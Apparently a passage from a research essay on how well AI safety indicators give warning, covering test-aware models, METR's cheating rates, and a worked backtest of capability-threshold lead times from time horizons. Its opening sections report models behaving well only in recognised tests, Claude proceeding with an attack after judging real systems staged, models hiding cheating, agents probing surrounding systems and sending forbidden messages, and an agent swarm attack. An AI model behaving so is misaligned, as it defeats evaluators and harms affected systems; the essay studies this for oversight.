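A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will make an indicator look too reassuring. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many but say so less often.

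Suppose the first explanation is right. Suppose also that both models would misbehave 10 per cent of the time in real use, but never in a test they recognise. The older model's measured rate would be 5.7 per cent and the newer one's 8.4 per cent. An alarm set at 7 per cent would go off for the newer model, even though it would behave no worse in real use.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts one of the incidents that Anthropic reported, in which Claude reasoned that an action would be a real attack and "not okay" if the systems were real. Claude then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead, but the systems were real. A model like this may do more harm in tests than in ordinary use, so its test results would exaggerate the danger.

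Some evidence suggests that models' recognition of tests matters less than many people fear. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, and notes that a paper from DeepMind and LASR found this too. It also warns that the measurements can be wrong. A detector scored an empty file as a covert violation, which made OpenAI's o1 model appear to be scheming.

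The meaning of METR's cheating rate may change over time. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the rate could therefore mean that training had removed the behaviour or that it had taught models to hide it. No threshold on the rate alone can distinguish these cases, so the indicator needs to be paired with a measure of concealment, such as the share of planted faults that the same auditors find.

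### Evidence that a score carries over

Researchers could test whether a threshold transfers to more severe events. They would set it using only the incidents that scored 5 on the scale of Shaffer Shane and colleagues, and check it on those that scored 7 or more. If the hit rate were 80 per cent for the minor incidents and 40 per cent for the serious ones, it would be unwise to assume 80 per cent for a catastrophe. If the hit rate were similar for both groups, the case for transfer would be stronger, though the 30 serious incidents are still far less severe than a catastrophe.

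The indicator should also work on models and companies that weren't used to choose it. METR could state now what cheating rate counts as an alarm, and for how many months, and apply the rule to every model it tests. The rule would have to cover unreleased models, since an unreleased model drove the July attack.

Changing the supposed cause is a more direct test. Huang and colleagues used further training and monitoring aimed at each model's particular weaknesses, and failure rates in their scenarios fell. This is evidence that the factors in the score help cause the failures, at least in the simulation. A similar test is possible for cheating. If the ChatGPT instructions that reduce attacks on infrastructure a hundredfold also sharply reduce cheating on ordinary software tasks, the attacks and the cheating probably share a cause. If cheating stays the same, the cheating rate is a weaker guide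 to such attacks than the July incident suggests.

Training records could add the time order that the simulations lack. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and forbidden messages between agents both became more common during the run. These trends came before the intrusion and involved the same behaviour, so they are better candidate indicators than a general count of incidents. But OpenAI had improved its detection methods with hindsight, and it reports the trends for a run already linked to the attack. Taking the same measurements on runs that led to no incident would show how often the trends are a false alarm.

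## Worked example: how much warning a capability threshold gives

AI models have already passed many levels of capability, so a researcher can use those levels as target events and score an indicator on past data. Suppose an alarm goes off when the best model reaches a quarter of the target level. The lead time is the number of months from the alarm until a model reaches the target.

### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

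Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, already includes alarms of this kind. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close the model is to each level. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, with a safety buffer between the two, so that an alert comes if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

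The framework does not set a fixed buffer size or testing interval. Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or move the threshold, if fast progress makes the buffer too small. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to correct a threshold that was too low, but it could also remove a false alarm from the record. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

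### METR's time horizon

Calculating a lead time in months requires a measure of capability with a published history. METR proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

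A model with a four-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, though it usually works much faster than the person. Successes are spread unevenly across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

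Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the starting date. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, citing The Information.

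The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

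### From a fraction to a number of months

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the number of doublings between the alert level and the target is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Therefore

lead time = D × log₂(target ÷ alert level)

An alert at a quarter of the target comes two doublings early. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 7.2 months.

This assumes that someone notices on the day a model passes the alert level. If a developer tests every six months, a model could pass the level just after a test, which leaves only 1.2 months of warning in the worst case. The tests may also understate what the model can do. If they understate it by a factor of two, a model that scores a quarter of the target is really at half of it. That shortens the warning by one doubling time, so in the worst case the alarm comes 2.4 months after the model has reached the target.

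| Doubling time | Lead time with continuous testing | Worst case with tests every six months | Worst case if tests also understate ability by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.0 months | 0 | 3.0 months late |
| 3.6 months (latest figure) | 7.2 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months late |
| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | 8.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.7 months late |
| 6 months | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 0 |

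Both assumptions are plausible. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. Long gaps between measurements also happen. METR added no models to its public log between 8 May and early September 2026, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

A developer can also use the formula to choose the buffer. With *u* for the factor by which tests understate ability, the ratio has to be at least

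target ÷ alert level = u × 2^((testing interval + required lead time) ÷ D)

Suppose the developer needs three months to put safeguards in place, tests every six months and allows for tests understating capability by a factor of two. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio of the target to the alert level is 2 × 2^(9 ÷ 3.6), or about 11, so the alert has to be set at an eleventh of the target. With monthly tests the ratio falls to 4.3, and an alert slightly below a quarter of the target is enough. Testing more often is probably better if the tests are affordable, because an alert at an eleventh of the target would come when most models were still far from dangerous.

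### Testing the alarm on levels already passed

The best models have passed horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and these crossings can serve as past events. Each event starts with the release of the first model whose central estimate reaches that horizon, and the alarm starts with the release of the first model to reach a quarter of it. Most of the estimates come from METR's January update. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

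| Target | Alert level | First model at the alert level | First model at the target | Lead time, by release dates | Lead time, from METR's publication of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | After GPT-4o (May 2024), and no later than o1 (December 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 2.7 to 9.4 months | None |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 9.0 months | 7.3 months |
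| 16 hours | 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |

The first lead time is a range because the best models passed 15 minutes at some point between GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1, which had one of about 40. The other two lead times differ by a factor of two, even though the alarm was set at a quarter of the target both times.

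The last column shows what an outsider could have known. METR did not publish the measure until March 2025, a month after a model had reached one hour, so nobody could have had that warning. The alarm for four hours would also have been late. METR's task suite at the time put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes, and the next candidate to reach an hour was o3, in April. The newer suite puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at exactly 60 minutes, which moves the alarm up from April to February.

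The formula would have overestimated the warning time. When METR introduced the measure, its long-run doubling time was seven months, which implies 14 months to go from one hour to four, but it took nine. METR had also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, and that figure would have given a much closer forecast of eight months. The formula overestimated again at the next level. In January 2026, the trend since 2023 implied 8.6 months to go from four hours to 16, but it took 4.4.

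Forecasters who knew the data well also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A doubling time estimated from past years will overstate the lead time whenever progress is accelerating.

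The backtest cannot show whether METR's tests understate ability. If the tests halved every horizon, the alarm and event dates would shift together, and the lead times would change little. The understatement matters when the alarm depends on a test score but the target is something a model can do in the world, as with Google DeepMind's critical levels.

### Deciding when an alarm was false

The longest horizon reached so far never falls, so without a time limit every alarm will eventually prove correct unless progress stops. Suppose an alarm counts as false if no model reaches the target within 12 months. An alert set at a quarter of the target is two doublings away from it, so the alarm is false if the doubling time averages more than six months. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, models would take 12.9 months to get from the alert level to the target, so every alarm would be false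 with a 12-month window but correct with an 18-month one.

Remeasuring old models can have the same effect. With a target of 15 minutes and an alert level of 3.75 minutes, GPT-4 set off the alarm in March 2023 on METR's older suite, where its horizon was 5.4 minutes. Fourteen months later, GPT-4o had reached only 9 minutes, so the alarm was false. On the newer suite, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and doesn't set off the alarm. GPT-4o sets it off in May 2024, unless another model did so earlier, and o1 passes 15 minutes that December, so the alarm is now correct.

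METR may also have to withdraw an alarm. It first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this in March to about 12 hours. An alarm set at a 14-hour horizon would have gone off on 20 February and been withdrawn 11 days later.

Counting false alarms by month would be uninformative here, so it is more useful to count the alarms and report how many were false. For the 16-hour target, the warning window opened in April 2025 and the alarm began that November. No month before the window had an alarm, so the monthly false-alarm rate is zero. The rate will also be zero for any other alarm that starts less than a year before its target and stays on.

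### The scorecard

The scorecard assumes that a developer needs six months to respond, for example to improve its security against theft of the model.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Longest 50 per cent time horizon of any model METR has measured |
| Target events | First model to reach 1, 4 and 16 hours |
| Threshold | A quarter of the target |
| Warning window | 12 months before the event |
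| Hits | 3 of 3 by release dates; 2 of 3 using what METR had published |
| False alarms | None for these targets; 1 for the 15-minute target on the older suite |
| Lead times by release dates | 2.7 to 9.4 months, 9.0 months, 4.4 months |
| Lead times from publication | None, 7.3 months, 3.6 months |
| Required lead time | 6 months (assumed) |
| Events with enough warning | 1 of 3, from publication |
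| Undecided alarms | 1, for a 64-hour target, since April 2026 |

Three hits out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37 per cent. The events are also not independent, because the model that reaches one level triggers the alarm for the next.

The undecided alarm began when Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model should have reached 64 hours around mid-November. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. If no model reaches 64 hours by April 2027, the alarm will count as false. However, METR has changed its tasks since the alarm began, so a fair result would require testing Mythos Preview on the new ones too.

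### Sudden jumps and tests that run out

The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in steps as companies release new models. Understanding AI notes that the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. If the best model is just below the alert level and the next one doubles its horizon, the alert comes when the horizon is already half the target. At the latest doubling time, this cuts the lead time from 7.2 months to 3.6, and a fourfold jump would leave none. Testing a model at intermediate stages of its training, as Google DeepMind's framework allows, could catch some of these jumps before release.

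Tests also have a ceiling. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

The effect is already large at 12 hours. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate, which is longer than the lead time from an alert at a quarter of the target. Raising an alarm requires a test that works at the alert level, and checking whether the alarm was right requires one that works at the target. For a 64-hour target, the older suite was already unreliable at the alert level.

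Multiplying the horizon by a given factor may be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The lead time for a 15-minute threshold is a poor guide to the lead time for a threshold of days, and the results for 4 and 16 hours are more relevant to future targets.

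### From capability to harm

A model can reach the target level without any harm following. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and harm may depend on other skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. If both kinds of horizon double every 3.6 months, screen-based tasks are 19 to 24 months behind. Attacks that depend on them, unlike attacks that need only code, would come much later than the software measure suggests.

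The gap may be even wider in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolation gives a length of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation. Critics have replied that real work includes some impossible tasks, which would make models look worse, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even a much smaller gap would matter, because an alarm could reflect the test score accurately and still come years before any danger.

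Models' poor judgement is one likely reason for the gap. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If automating AI research depends on this kind of judgement, a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that automation is close.

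Harm can also occur before the target is reached. METR measures one agent at a time on self-contained tasks, so its horizon does not capture what large groups of agents can do together. About 700 cooperating agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a threshold based on a single agent's horizon might not have warned of it.

A threshold based on effects avoids part of this problem but gives less warning. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same week. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as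 the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If so, the company's warning had no lead time. The crossing is hard for outsiders to date because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

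Faster research would also shorten the warning from every other capability threshold. If it cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, an alert at a quarter of the target would come 3.6 months before the target instead of 7.2. A developer that tested every six months could then learn of the alert as late as 2.4 months after a model had reached the target, even if its tests were perfectly accurate.
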